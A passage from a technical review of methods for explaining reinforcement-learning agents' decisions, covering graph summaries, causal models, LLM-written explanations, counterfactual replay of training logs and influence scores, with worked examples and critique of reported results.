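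Liu and colleagues measured fidelity on about 2,000 simulated steps in each of five tasks and averaged it over ten graphs. CAPS did as well as or better than two earlier graph methods in every task except Cliffworld, where the agent was so predictable that Topin and Veloso's method could memorise what it did.

In the first user study, 163 online workers saw one frame of Mountain Car. They had to find the matching node in a graph. After learning the correct node, they had to choose the agent's next action.

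| Graph shown | People | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso's method | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues' method | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract reports 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, and its introduction applies those figures to people who got both the state and the action right. The detailed results give 70% and 16%. The advantage is large either way, but neither of the other graphs had verbal labels. The study therefore shows that people can find their place much more easily in a graph with verbal labels, but not that CAPS groups the states better.

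In a second study, students could ask "what if" questions about two agents. The abstract is again more favourable than the results. It reports that 68.2% of users became more confident that they understood the agent, but the tables show 29% for one task and 48% for the other. In each task, nearly a fifth became less confident. Everyone saw the CAPS graph, so there was no comparison group without it.

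### Models of what actions lead to

A record of an agent's choices isn't enough to answer "Why not?" questions, which are about actions the agent didn't take. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) answer them with an *action influence model*, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each arrow is labelled with an action and shows that the action changes one variable in a way that depends on another.

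People draw the diagram by hand, and the algorithm estimates the size of each effect from the records by fitting a regression equation for each variable and action. When it draws a record (s, a, r, s′) from the replay data, it updates only the equations for action *a*. The main test used a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. In this test, for example, each record of the agent building a supply depot helps train an equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

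The method answers "why build a supply depot?" by following the diagram's arrows from that action to the end of the chain. More depots lead to more army units, which lead to more destroyed enemy units and buildings. The method treats the variables at the end of the chain as the goal. In longer chains, the answer leaves out the middle links.

Madumal and colleagues also work through the question "why not build barracks?". The agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units, and it has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. The arrows from barracks also lead to army units and then to destroyed enemies. The method then works out when, according to the model, building barracks would be the right choice. Those conditions are the same as the current ones, except that there are 3 supply depots instead of 1. The answer uses only this difference: it is more desirable to build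 supply depots, in order to have more of them, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

People chose the variables, the arrows and the wording of this answer, although it reads like the agent's reasoning. They also chose the goal, which is whatever their arrows end at. The answer doesn't use the agent's policy or Q-values. A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), accounts for the agent's choices with a decision tree that represents its policy, and adds a prediction of an important later action that the current one makes possible.

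Madumal and colleagues tested whether the original model could predict the agent's next action. They assumed that a good agent takes the action with the biggest effect, so they picked the action whose equation predicted the largest change. This prediction was correct up to 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 86% in four standard test problems, depending on the problem and the type of regression. It was about 57% for a walking robot with continuous actions, which the method can't handle accurately. They don't report the accuracy of always guessing the most common action, so the 94.7% is hard to judge.

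They also ran a study with 120 people in four equal groups. Each participant watched five clips of the StarCraft II agent. Three groups could ask "why" and "why not" questions, while the fourth got no explanations. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know".

| Explanations | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
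| Action influence model | 10.90 |
| More detailed version of the model | 10.20 |
| Only the variables relevant to the action | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The simpler action influence model did significantly better than the bottom two conditions, but the detailed version did not. Participants given the simpler model's explanations scored 2.4 points more than those given none, equivalent to getting a little more than one extra clip right out of eight. Those given no explanations scored barely more than the 8 points they would have got for answering "I don't know" every time. Participants rated the causal explanations as more complete and satisfying than those based on relevant variables, but trust did not differ significantly.

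*A Bayesian Network Approach to Explainable Reinforcement Learning with Distal Information* tries to learn even the arrows between variables from stored transitions. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, with probabilities for each dependence. In a simulated taxi task, two standard algorithms drew arrows from the reward to the action, even though the reward comes afterwards. The version that the paper adopts avoids this mistake by using rules set by people: each feature influences its own later value, the dependences stay the same over time, and every feature of the current state influences the action, which influences every feature of the next state.

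That last rule limits the diagram's use as an explanation, because it puts an arrow from every feature to the action even if the agent ignores some of them. The arrows therefore don't show which features the agent uses, though the fitted probabilities might show only a weak effect for the ignored ones.

*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, whose simulations came up earlier, avoids arrows altogether. It uses a model that predicts the next state, which it can learn from records, and compares the agent's policy with the one the user has in mind. To construct the user's alternative, called the *foil*, it adds a bonus to the agent's Q-values:

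$$Q_{\text{foil}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{agent}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{user}}(s,a).$$

At J, a bonus of 1.6 for the ledge would exceed the detour's lead of 1.5. The bonus shrinks with distance from the state in the question, so the foil gradually returns to the agent's normal behaviour. The method then simulates both policies, translates the states and outcomes into the user's concepts, and lists the differences.

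The junction log would severely limit this method. Someone would have to label the fall, because the log contains no such label, and the estimated chance of falling would be based on two attempts. The method simulates a single path for each policy by following the most probable transition at every step. If the agent crossed the ledge safely once more, the estimated chance of a fall would drop to one in three and the simulated path would contain no fall. The paper also suggests keeping all possible transitions with their probabilities, which would preserve the fall but give the user more to read.

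The evidence for this method is thin. In a pilot survey, 82 people compared example explanations for a small grid world and preferred detailed ones that covered the agent's overall strategy. These preferences don't show whether they understood the agent.

### Language models that put the rules into prose

Most of these methods express their answers through fixed templates, which sound stilted. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use a language model to write the explanation instead. They fit a decision tree to the agent's behaviour and extract the rules that lead to the action being explained. They then prompt the language model with these rules, a description of the environment and a few examples. The rules are meant to limit *hallucination*, in which a language model presents false information as fact.

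The researchers tested this on a simulated rescue mission, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed hand-written strategies, so the true reason for each action was known. Under "Rescue", they dealt with rubble and victims as soon as possible, while under "Search" they explored every room first. An expert checked 20 of GPT-4's explanations for each condition. The table gives the share of explanations that identified the agent's strategy and, after the slash, its specific goal.

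| Strategy and situation | With rules from the tree | With recorded states and actions | With no record of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, long-term goal | 70% / 75% | 75% / 75% | 25% / 25% |
| Rescue, short-term goal | 100% / 100% | 75% / 75% | 90% / 95% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90% / 85% | 60% / 75% | 70% / 75% |
| Search, long-term goal | 90% / 25% | 40% / 5% | 20% / 15% |
| Search, short-term goal | 100% / 70% | 70% / 95% | 40% / 90% |
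| Search, ambiguous | 90% / 35% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The last column shows that, without any information about how the agent behaved, GPT-4 still identified the right goal in 95% of the short-term Rescue cases, presumably because anyone would expect a rescuer to clear rubble. It was never right in the ambiguous Search cases, where the agent ignored rubble in order to explore. An explanation can therefore be correct because the agent did what was expected, but an auditor is usually more interested in agents that behave unexpectedly.

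The rules helped a great deal with the strategy but much less with the goal. In the ambiguous Search cases, 65% of the explanations failed to identify the right goal, and 75% failed with long-term goals. Zhang and colleagues report significantly fewer hallucinations with the rules than with other encodings of the agent's behaviour, but the failures to identify goals are still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the explanations as evidence of an agent's goal.

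The rules also did not always help GPT-4 predict the agent's next action. In the short-term Rescue cases, it was right 40% of the time with the rules, 75% with recorded states and actions, and 65% with neither. When GPT-4o ranked explanations of a Pac-Man agent, it judged those GPT-4 had written without any record most correct in 40% of cases, and those based on the tree most correct in 32%.

Lay readers have trouble catching the errors. Participants found the tree-based explanations about as helpful as a human expert's for predicting the agent's next action, but Zhang and colleagues observed that people struggled to recognise hallucinated facts. Fluent prose also hides the fact that the language model is interpreting a tree that only approximates the agent's policy.

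### Why matching the agent's actions is not enough

In one of Zhang and colleagues' ambiguous states, the engineer moves east, toward an unexplored room under the Search strategy or toward rubble under Rescue. A surrogate that predicts "east" is right in both cases, so its fidelity in that state does not indicate which strategy the engineer follows.

More records can help, but only if they include situations where the possible reasons predict different actions. Suppose that a longer deployment log from the junction also included the weather, and that the agent took the detour exactly when the ledge was wet. If the ledge was wet every night and dry every day, a tree that splits on "wet" and a tree that splits on "dark" would both match every logged action but give readers different reasons for the detour. The fitting algorithm would score the two splits equally, so its choice between them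 would be arbitrary. The agent's network might rely on either feature or on some mixture of the two, and the trees would not disagree until there was a dry night or a wet day.

A surrogate could choose the same action as the agent in every possible state but arrive at it differently. The junction agent takes the detour because 1.5 is larger than 0. A table with the entry "at J, take the detour" produces the same action without comparing anything. Once the agent has stopped learning, observing more of its behaviour can't distinguish the two. The table is enough for predicting actions, but it can't show how far the value of the ledge would have to rise before the agent chose differently.

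Bewley and Lawry accept that studying an agent only from the outside has inherent limits, but defend it as a practical way to check performance when the internals are unavailable or too hard to understand. That is a reasonable defence of TripleTree. Zhang and colleagues go further by treating a decision tree's rules as an approximation of the agent's rationale, from which one can infer the agent's possible intent, though they acknowledge that the tree doesn't model causes. High fidelity alone doesn't justify treating the rules this way.

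Someone who can run the policy can test the surrogate better by changing one feature at a time, for instance by giving the network a dry night as input, and checking whether its action changes as the surrogate predicts. Zhang and colleagues also query the agent on new states when they fit their tree, using an algorithm called DAgger. It lets the tree act, collects the states that the tree reaches, and trains the tree on what the agent would have done there. This corrects errors in states that the agent would seldom visit, but it requires an agent that can respond to new states. A stored log doesn't contain those responses, even though Zhang and colleagues describe their method as based only on observed states and actions.

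## Tracing a decision to past experience by removing records and replaying the rest

To find which experiences led an agent to choose an action, researchers remove an experience from the training log, recompute what the agent would have learned from the rest, and check whether it would still choose the same action. This *counterfactual* test can identify influential experiences that a surrogate can't, because a surrogate only describes how the agent behaves now.

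The cleanest version is *exact replay*, which reruns the logged updates in their original order, with or without some of the records. It requires the records, the starting values, the step sizes and the order of the updates. The junction log has all of these, so the test takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

### Removing the fall

With the whole log, the agent ends with a value of 1.5 for the detour and 0 for the ledge. Suppose we drop the record of the fall, (E, on, end, −10), and repeat all the other updates. Q(E, on) then stays at 5, and the last update gives Q(J, ledge) = 2.5 + 0.5 × (0 + 5 − 2.5) = 3.75. The agent now prefers the ledge, so its choice of the detour depended on the fall.

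Dropping the record removes both the penalty of −10 and an update in which the episode ended at E. To separate their effects, we keep the record but set its reward to 0. Q(E, on) then decreases from 5 to 2.5, and Q(J, ledge) stays at 2.5, which still beats the detour. So the ledge trails by 1.5 with the full log, leads by 1 without the penalty, and leads by 2.25 without the record. The fall therefore shifted the comparison by 3.75. The penalty accounts for 2.5 of this, and the other 1.25 comes from the update itself, which would have lowered the value of E even with a reward of 0.

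The fall is not the only record that the choice depends on, as we can see by removing each of the six in turn.

| Record removed | Q(J, detour) | Q(J, ledge) | Choice at J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0 | Detour |
| Episode 1: (J, detour, D, 0) | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Episode 1: (D, on, end, +6) | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Episode 2: (J, ledge, E, 0) | 1.5 | −1.25 | Detour |
| Episode 2: (E, on, end, +10) | 1.5 | −2.5 | Detour |
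| Episode 3: (J, ledge, E, 0) | 1.5 | 2.5 | Ledge |
| Episode 3: (E, on, end, −10) | 1.5 | 3.75 | Ledge |

Removing the record of the agent's step onto the ledge in episode 3 also reverses the choice. The step earned no reward, but its update passed the lower value of E back to J. Without either record from episode 1, the two actions tie and the choice depends on how the software breaks ties. "Because it fell" is a fair answer, but it cites only the most striking of several records the decision depended on.

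Removing one record at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the agent explores the ledge in a fourth episode and falls again. Q(J, ledge) drops to −3.125. Removing only the first fall raises it to 0.625, and removing only the second raises it to −1.25. Both values are below 1.5, so neither fall seems to matter. If we remove both, the value is 4.375 and the agent takes the ledge. For this reason, researchers who use the test on real agents usually remove groups of records.

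### Update order and the fixed log

The example updates each episode from its last step to its first. Many agents instead learn from each step as it happens, so suppose we apply the same rule to the same six records in the order they occurred. After episode 1, the detour is worth 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0 − 0) = 0, because the agent has learned nothing about D yet. The ledge is also worth 0 after episode 2. In episode 3, the agent updates the ledge to 2.5 while Q(E, on) is still 5, and only then learns about the fall.

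The final values at J are 2.5 for the ledge and 0 for the detour, so identical records lead the agent to the opposite choice. The fall also has no effect on this choice, since Q(J, ledge) is 2.5 with or without it. An auditor who has every record but doesn't know the update order can't tell whether the fall influenced the agent, or even which route it prefers.

Another problem is that replay keeps records that the agent would probably never have collected without the removed ones. Suppose we remove all of episode 2, the safe crossing. Before episode 3, the agent would then have valued the detour at 1.5 and the ledge at 0. Under the exploration scheme described earlier, it would have taken the detour with a probability of 0.95, so it would probably not have fallen. The replay still includes the fall and ends with the ledge at −2.5. This is exactly what the agent would have learned from the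 edited log, but it may be a poor estimate of how the agent would have turned out if episode 2 had never happened.

Training a new agent in the environment would answer that question better. But chance affects what each new agent encounters, so researchers would need many runs to separate the effect of the missing experience from ordinary variation.

### A driving agent and its bad experiences

*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) applies exact replay to a simulated car. The agent uses Q-learning and keeps its values in a table, so replay can recompute everything it learned. For each update, the log contains the state, action, reward, next state and termination flag. It also contains the step size, the episode and step numbers, the source of the action (the learner or a rule-based teacher) and a label for any safety or task event. The junction log has no such label.

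A *bad experience* is any update with an event label, whatever its reward. For the car, the events include collisions, leaving the road and minor hazards such as touching the lane edge or failing to yield to a pedestrian. The car loses 100 points for leaving the road, which also ends the episode, and 1 point for a minor hazard.

Irfan and colleagues replay the log in three ways. FULL keeps every update and reproduces the trained agent exactly. SKIP leaves out the bad experiences. NEUTRALIZE keeps them but removes the event penalty from the reward. If we treat the fall as the only bad experience at the junction, we get the same ledge values as above, 0 with FULL, 3.75 with SKIP and 2.5 with NEUTRALIZE.

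The car drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, and chooses one of nine combinations of steering and pedals every 0.2 seconds. It bases each choice on seven coarse features, such as speed and the distance to an object. Training has six stages, progressing from a straight road to a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Each stage starts with the table learned in the previous one, and the replays change only the current stage. For the full task, they cover only the last 1,200 episodes. The results table shows how often each version reached the goal from 40 new starting positions.

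| Stage | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

On the full task, the agent reached the goal from 33 starts when it kept its bad experiences and from none when it didn't. It also failed every time when it kept the experiences but lost the penalties. In half of the stages, though, the bad experiences made almost no difference.

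NEUTRALIZE did much worse than SKIP in the loop and pedestrian stages, even though it changes less of each record. An update without its penalty still credits a dangerous action with the car's progress, so the agent may come to prefer that action. From one starting point, the NEUTRALIZE agent hits the pedestrian, while the FULL agent stops.

SKIP has a different side effect, which is easiest to see in CliffWalking, one of the paper's six small test problems. The trained agent values stepping right from the start, which takes it off the cliff, at −109.17. SKIP removes every fall, so this value stays at its initial 0 and the agent keeps walking off the cliff until time runs out. The agent's behavior without the experience therefore depends on the initial value the programmer chose. In FrozenLake, falling into a hole has a reward of 0, so NEUTRALIZE can't change anything, but SKIP lowers the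 success rate from 11.0% to 7.5%, which shows that an agent can learn from a bad outcome even if it carries no penalty.

The fall from 33 to 0 might also be due to the number of updates removed rather than their content, since bad experiences make up about 22% of the updates in the full task. Irfan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison. The NEUTRALIZE result partly addresses this concern, because the agent still fails from all 40 starts even though every update is kept.

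### From the whole log to one decision

To explain single decisions, Irfan and colleagues asked why the trained agent chose action A rather than action B, the choice of a SKIP or NEUTRALIZE agent that was about to fail. They looked at the failing agent's last ten decisions and took the latest one at which the trained agent would have acted differently. Merging repeated cases left 47 decisions to explain. For each one, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal would make the trained agent no longer choose A. For NEUTRALIZE agents, they removed only the penalties.

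The search found a group of records for each of the 47 decisions. In 46 of them, the agent switched to B rather than a third action, and in 25, removing a single record was enough. Most groups consisted of records in which the agent had tried B in the same state and the attempt had ended badly.

In one example, the car approaches a junction, and the trained agent steers left and brakes rather than driving straight on with the throttle open. In training episode 435, driving straight on from this state had taken the car off the road, and the update from that record lowered the action's value from 41.65 to 32.53. The trained agent prefers to steer left and brake by a margin of 6.14. Without the record, it prefers to drive straight on by 1.49. If the record stays but its penalty is removed, the agent still prefers to steer left and brake, by 0.48. At our junction, either change was enough to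 reverse the choice.

The figure of 46 out of 47 should be interpreted cautiously because the search was designed to find records that would change the decision. The control tests are more informative. Removing the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed the choice, but this is unsurprising in a table, where most records don't affect a given state. Removing ordinary experiences of B from the same state changed 6 of the 26 decisions for which such records existed, so some decisions also depend on ordinary experience.

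Many of the agent's choices were also very close. In the full task, the median gap between its two best actions was 0.009, so small changes to the log can easily reverse a decision. The margin in the episode 435 example was much larger, at 6.14. In 5 of the 47 cases, the agent's preferred action had never received an update in that state, and 4 cases were exact ties.

Irfan and colleagues also tested whether the explained decisions mattered for driving. They let a failing agent drive up to the decision and then handed control to the trained agent, which reached the goal in 3 of 9 valid cases. In the other six, the handover came one to four steps before the car left the road, too late for even the trained agent to recover. When they repeated the test without the explaining records, the agent failed in all nine cases. Nine cases are very few, and the trained agent had passed through the explained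 state by itself in only 38 of the 140 cases the researchers started from.

The work has other limits. Each stage had a single training run, so the results describe one table of values. The log was fixed, but real retraining would also have changed what the agent explored and when the teacher stepped in. Exact replay of this kind works only for agents that keep their values in a table, and most agents of practical interest are neural networks.

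### Retraining without clusters of trajectories

*Offline* reinforcement learning avoids the problem of the fixed log, because the agent learns entirely from stored data and collects none of its own. Removing some of the data can't change what the rest would have been. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, use this setting to attribute the decisions of neural networks to the trajectories behind them. Ideally, they would find the smallest set of trajectories whose absence changes a decision. But even 60 trajectories have about 10¹⁸ possible subsets, and each would require retraining, so the researchers remove clusters of similar trajectories instead. The method has five steps:

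1. A neural network for sequences converts each trajectory into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, by averaging its outputs over all the states, actions and rewards.
2. A clustering algorithm groups trajectories with similar embeddings.
3. The researchers combine the embeddings into one description of the whole dataset, $\bar d$, and do the same for the dataset without each cluster $j$, which gives $\bar d_j$.
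4. They retrain the agent without each cluster, keeping the algorithm, the initial weights and all other settings the same. This gives one new policy $\pi_j$ per cluster.
5. For the state in question, they find the new policies whose actions differ most from the original action. If several tie, they choose the one whose dataset changed least.

In symbols, the method attributes the decision in state $s$ to the cluster

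$$c = \arg\min_{j \in K} W(\bar d, \bar d_j), \qquad K = \arg\max_j \,\text{dist}\big(\pi(s), \pi_j(s)\big),$$

where $W$ is a measure of the distance between two dataset descriptions.

In the junction log, the explanation depends on how the episodes are clustered. If each episode is its own cluster, removing episode 3, the fall, leaves the ledge's value at 2.5 and reverses the agent's choice, so episode 3 is a candidate explanation. But episode 2, the safe crossing, differs from episode 3 only in the final reward, so an algorithm could easily group them together. Removing both leaves the ledge at its initial value of 0 and the agent still takes the detour, so the method would miss the fall.

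Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with 60 trajectories, in the submarine game Seaquest with 717, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 1,000. They cut the Seaquest and HalfCheetah trajectories into pieces of 30 and 25 steps so that each piece would show a single skill. The clusters they found had recognisable themes, such as falling into lava or refilling oxygen. The method attributed a move to the right in one grid cell partly to trajectories that had never come near that cell. This is plausible because learning passes rewards back over many steps.

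The Seaquest results are harder to interpret. Whichever of the eight clusters was removed, the retrained agent chose a different action from the original in 90% to 94% of states. If removing any cluster changes nearly every decision, the change does little to identify which cluster mattered, and the tie-break largely determines the attribution. Consistent with this, the two clusters whose removal altered the dataset description least received 57% of the attributions. A useful control would be to retrain on the complete data with a different random seed. If that agent also disagreed with the original in nine states out of ten, most of the differences would come from the training process and not from the missing trajectories.

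The researchers also ran a study with ten people who knew the grid world well. When participants picked the trajectory that best explained a move, they chose one of the method's attributions 70% of the time. When they marked all relevant trajectories, nine people on average chose one of the attributed trajectories, but participants rated another no more relevant than a random one. Deshmukh and colleagues take the disagreements as evidence that people overlook the real causes of a decision. The disagreements could equally mean that the method attributed the decision to the wrong trajectories, and comparing its attributions with human opinion can't show which explanation is right.

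### Two attempts to reproduce the results

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, a reproducibility study, examined four claims from the original paper.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimated value of the starting state | Partly holds |
| Trajectories in a cluster share a high-level pattern of behaviour | Partly holds |
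| Distant trajectories influence the agent's decisions | Partly holds |
| People correctly identify the trajectories behind a decision | Not supported |

Deshmukh and colleagues' own results qualify the first claim. In Seaquest, the starting value was 86.0 with all the data. It rose to 87.3 and 89.2 when they removed certain clusters, and fell to 3.0 when they removed another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues judged the experiments in the original human study too limited to support the claim.

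Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), a separate team, were more positive in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*. They rebuilt the Seaquest and HalfCheetah experiments, for which the original code was not available, and concluded that the method was effective. However, their larger human study suggested that people found the explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments, where explanations are most needed.

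Some of the difficulty may come from the length of the trajectories. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) argue that attributing an action to a whole trajectory is too vague, because a long trajectory can contain several distinct behaviours. They divide the trajectories into segments of meaningful behaviour, then attribute actions to those segments.

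### Agents with more than one objective

*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) extends the cluster method to agents that balance several objectives. A user specifies the balance with weights, such as 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for saving energy. *TREX* aims to identify which behaviours push the agent towards one objective and away from another.

For each set of weights, the researchers record 25 episodes of a trained "expert" agent and cut them into overlapping 20-step segments, which they encode and cluster. They train a smaller agent on all the segments and further agents on the segments without each cluster. For each objective $i$, they calculate the relative loss of return when cluster $c$ is missing, and then combine the losses for the two objectives into a score:

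$$\Delta R^i = \frac{R^i_{\text{all}} - R^i_{c}}{R^i_{\text{all}}}, \qquad \text{score}(c) = \big|\,w_1\,\Delta R^1 - w_2\,\Delta R^2\,\big|.$$

The score is high when the weighted losses differ sharply, especially when removing a cluster improves one objective and harms the other. (The printed formula repeats $\Delta R^1$ in the second term, which must be a mistake, since the results use both objectives.) The published scores omit the weights for HalfCheetah but include them for the other two robots, so readers can't compare scores between tasks.

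The clearest result comes from HalfCheetah with equal weights. Removing the first cluster raised the speed return from 1,781 to 2,387 and lowered the energy-saving return from 2,129 to 1,813. Removing the third lowered the speed return to 1,273 and raised the energy-saving return to 2,360. In video of typical segments, the robot took short, slow hops in the first cluster and longer strides in the third, which fits these figures. The paper's discussion section describes the opposite effect for removing the first cluster, but the video supports the table. When speed had a weight of 0.75, removing any of the clusters changed the returns by less than 5%.

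The recordings are a log of the expert's deployment, so removing a cluster affects only what the smaller agent can imitate. The result can't show which experiences taught the expert to hop or stride. The imitation is also imperfect. In a swimming task with equal weights, the return for speed was 130 for the expert and 100 for the smaller agent trained on all the segments, which is 23% lower. For two of the three clusters, removing the cluster changed this return by about 26%, which is hardly larger than the imitation error. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also acknowledge that the method requires training a new agent for every cluster and is sensitive to how they encode and cluster the segments.

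### Where replay breaks down for neural networks

In principle, engineers could replay a neural network's training log as they can a table's. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, using language models that had learned to solve mathematics problems and logic puzzles. During training, the model writes several answers to each problem, a checker marks each answer right or wrong, and the algorithm adjusts the model. Each answer is a *rollout*, a trajectory in which every action adds a small piece of text. The researchers saved all the answers from 1,000 training steps, 4,096 per step, in their original order.

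They then went back to the untrained starting model and repeated the original updates on the saved answers, with the same rewards and settings. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems improved at first, then dropped to nearly zero by step 100. With a standard correction for differences between the two models, the replay's accuracy followed the original run's until about step 600, then dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

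Perfectly repeatable updates would have reproduced the original run, but large neural networks rarely repeat a calculation exactly, and tiny numerical differences add up. The learning rule can then make them grow. For an answer $y$ to problem $x$ with reward $r$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the update is proportional to

$$(r - p)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $p$ is the model's rate of correct answers on that problem and $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction that makes the answer more likely. The $r$ part makes correct answers more likely. The $-p$ part, called the *baseline*, makes every sampled answer less likely. In ordinary training, the baseline has no effect on average because the answers come from the model that is learning from them. In a replay, they come from the original model $\pi$, which may differ from the replayed model $\hat\pi$. Sheng and colleagues show that the average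 update then increases, up to a positive weight,

$$-\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{+} \,\|\, \hat\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi).$$

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\pi^{+}$ is the original model's distribution over correct answers only. The first term pulls the replayed model towards the correct answers, while the second pushes it away from the original model. If the original model gives an answer 50% of the time and the replayed model gives it 51%, for example, the baseline part of the update pushes the 51% higher, so the gap can widen from one step to the next.

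The remedy was *maximum likelihood replay*, which trains the model to make every saved answer more likely, right or wrong, with one update per batch and no rewards. This pulls the 51% back towards 50%. Across four sets of problems, the replayed model's accuracy stayed within 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the original's on average throughout training. On the logic puzzles, it learned almost everything the original had learned, although the starting model could solve only 2% of them in one attempt.

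A model can improve by imitating wrong answers as well as right ones, because later batches contain better answers. In the original run, the rewards from each batch were used to update the model, which then wrote the next batch. A model that imitates the batches in order therefore improves as they do.

The order of replay matters here, as it did at the junction. When the researchers replayed the batches in reverse, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 57% to 70% within 100 updates, close to the original's final level, then fell back to about 57% as the replay reached the earliest answers. A shuffled order gave a result in between. Repeating only the final batch 200 times brought the model within one percentage point of the original's final performance on the same problems. A smaller language model needed the last 50 batches to get that close.

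In an appendix, Sheng and colleagues report that replaying the original updates worked for an image classifier trained by reinforcement learning, so the collapse does not happen with every neural network. The final accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of the original. Imitation did slightly worse than a single guess there, at 56% compared with 60%.

### Reproducing behaviour and explaining it

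Maximum likelihood replay is a poor basis for removal tests because it reproduces the model's learned behavior without reproducing how the model learned it. A record of a wrong answer made that answer less likely in the original training, but the same record makes it more likely in the replay. Removing the record from the replay and measuring the change could therefore give the wrong sign for its influence.

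Removing the first 999 batches barely affects the copy, so someone relying on a removal test would also wrongly conclude that early training was irrelevant. The original model could write the answers in the last batch only because it had learned from the earlier ones.

An imitator also can't learn the effect of the original model's last update, because the model produced its final batch before that update. Missing one update in a thousand hardly matters for a language model, but it matters a great deal at the junction. The agent chose the ledge the last two times it was there, and it fell in the last episode. The log contains no later choice that reflects the fall, so an imitator that followed those two choices would keep taking the ledge.

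Replaying the original updates would at least address the right question, but better hardware or more careful software would not make it reliable for these language models. Even if engineers could repeat every calculation exactly, removing a record would make the replayed model differ slightly from the one that wrote the later answers, and the baseline could then enlarge that difference as before. If the model's behaviour changed, they couldn't tell how much was due to the missing record and how much to the instability. Irfan and colleagues don't face this problem, because Q-learning can use records from a different policy and they use a table, so there is no network to destabilise. For neural networks that learn from their own output, researchers mostly settle for estimating a record's influence from gradients, without replaying the rest of training.

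## Estimating a record's influence when retraining is too costly

Retraining an agent without each of its records in turn is rarely practical. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this would take about 462 days for an agent that controls a simulated humanoid robot, even if the records were removed in groups of 5,000. Researchers can instead calculate an *influence score*, an estimate of how much a training record changed some chosen quantity, such as the probability of an action.

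Such scores are common in supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of examples. Removing one photograph from an image classifier's training set doesn't change the other photographs, but removing one record in reinforcement learning can change other records, because of the loop between policy and records described earlier. Hu and colleagues warn that scores which ignore this loop can be badly wrong, and that the errors may compound from one round of training to the next. The loop is also hard to include, because the agent draws its actions at random and a random draw can't be differentiated with ordinary calculus.

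### PPO and the local score

Hu and colleagues avoid the loop by looking at one round of PPO at a time, since the buffer doesn't change while the agent trains on it. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage estimate $\hat A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The objective is to maximise

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)\Big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

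$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\rho$ is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a record stops affecting the policy once its action has become 20% more likely, if the advantage is positive, or 20% less likely, if it is negative. This keeps the policy from changing too much in one round.

To score a record, an auditor first chooses a target $f$. Hu and colleagues use two:

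$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat A^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big].$$

The first is the log-probability of one action in one state. The second is a stand-in for the agent's return, averaged over records from a reference policy (the policy at the start of the round). It increases when better-than-average actions become more likely. It replaces the actual return because actual returns are noisy and every new policy visits different states, so there is no fixed test set.

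The score of record $z_i$ adds up a product of two gradients over the training steps $j$ that use the record:

$$I_i = \sum_j \nabla f(\theta_j) \cdot \nabla L(\theta_j, z_i).$$

A gradient lists how much a quantity changes with each weight. The product is positive if training on the record raises the target, and negative if it lowers the target. This approach adapts TracIn, a method from supervised learning.

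For example, suppose a PPO agent gathers the three junction episodes in one round. It has one adjustable number for the ledge and one for the detour. These start equal, so each route has a probability of 0.5. The agent values J at 2, the average of the three returns, and its advantage estimate is the return minus 2. The target is the log-probability of the detour.

| Record at J | Return | Advantage | Score at the start of the round |
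|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1: detour | 6 | +4 | 4 × 0.5 = +2 |
| Episode 2: ledge, then a safe crossing | 10 | +8 | 8 × (−0.5) = −4 |
| Episode 3: ledge, then a fall | −10 | −12 | −12 × (−0.5) = +6 |

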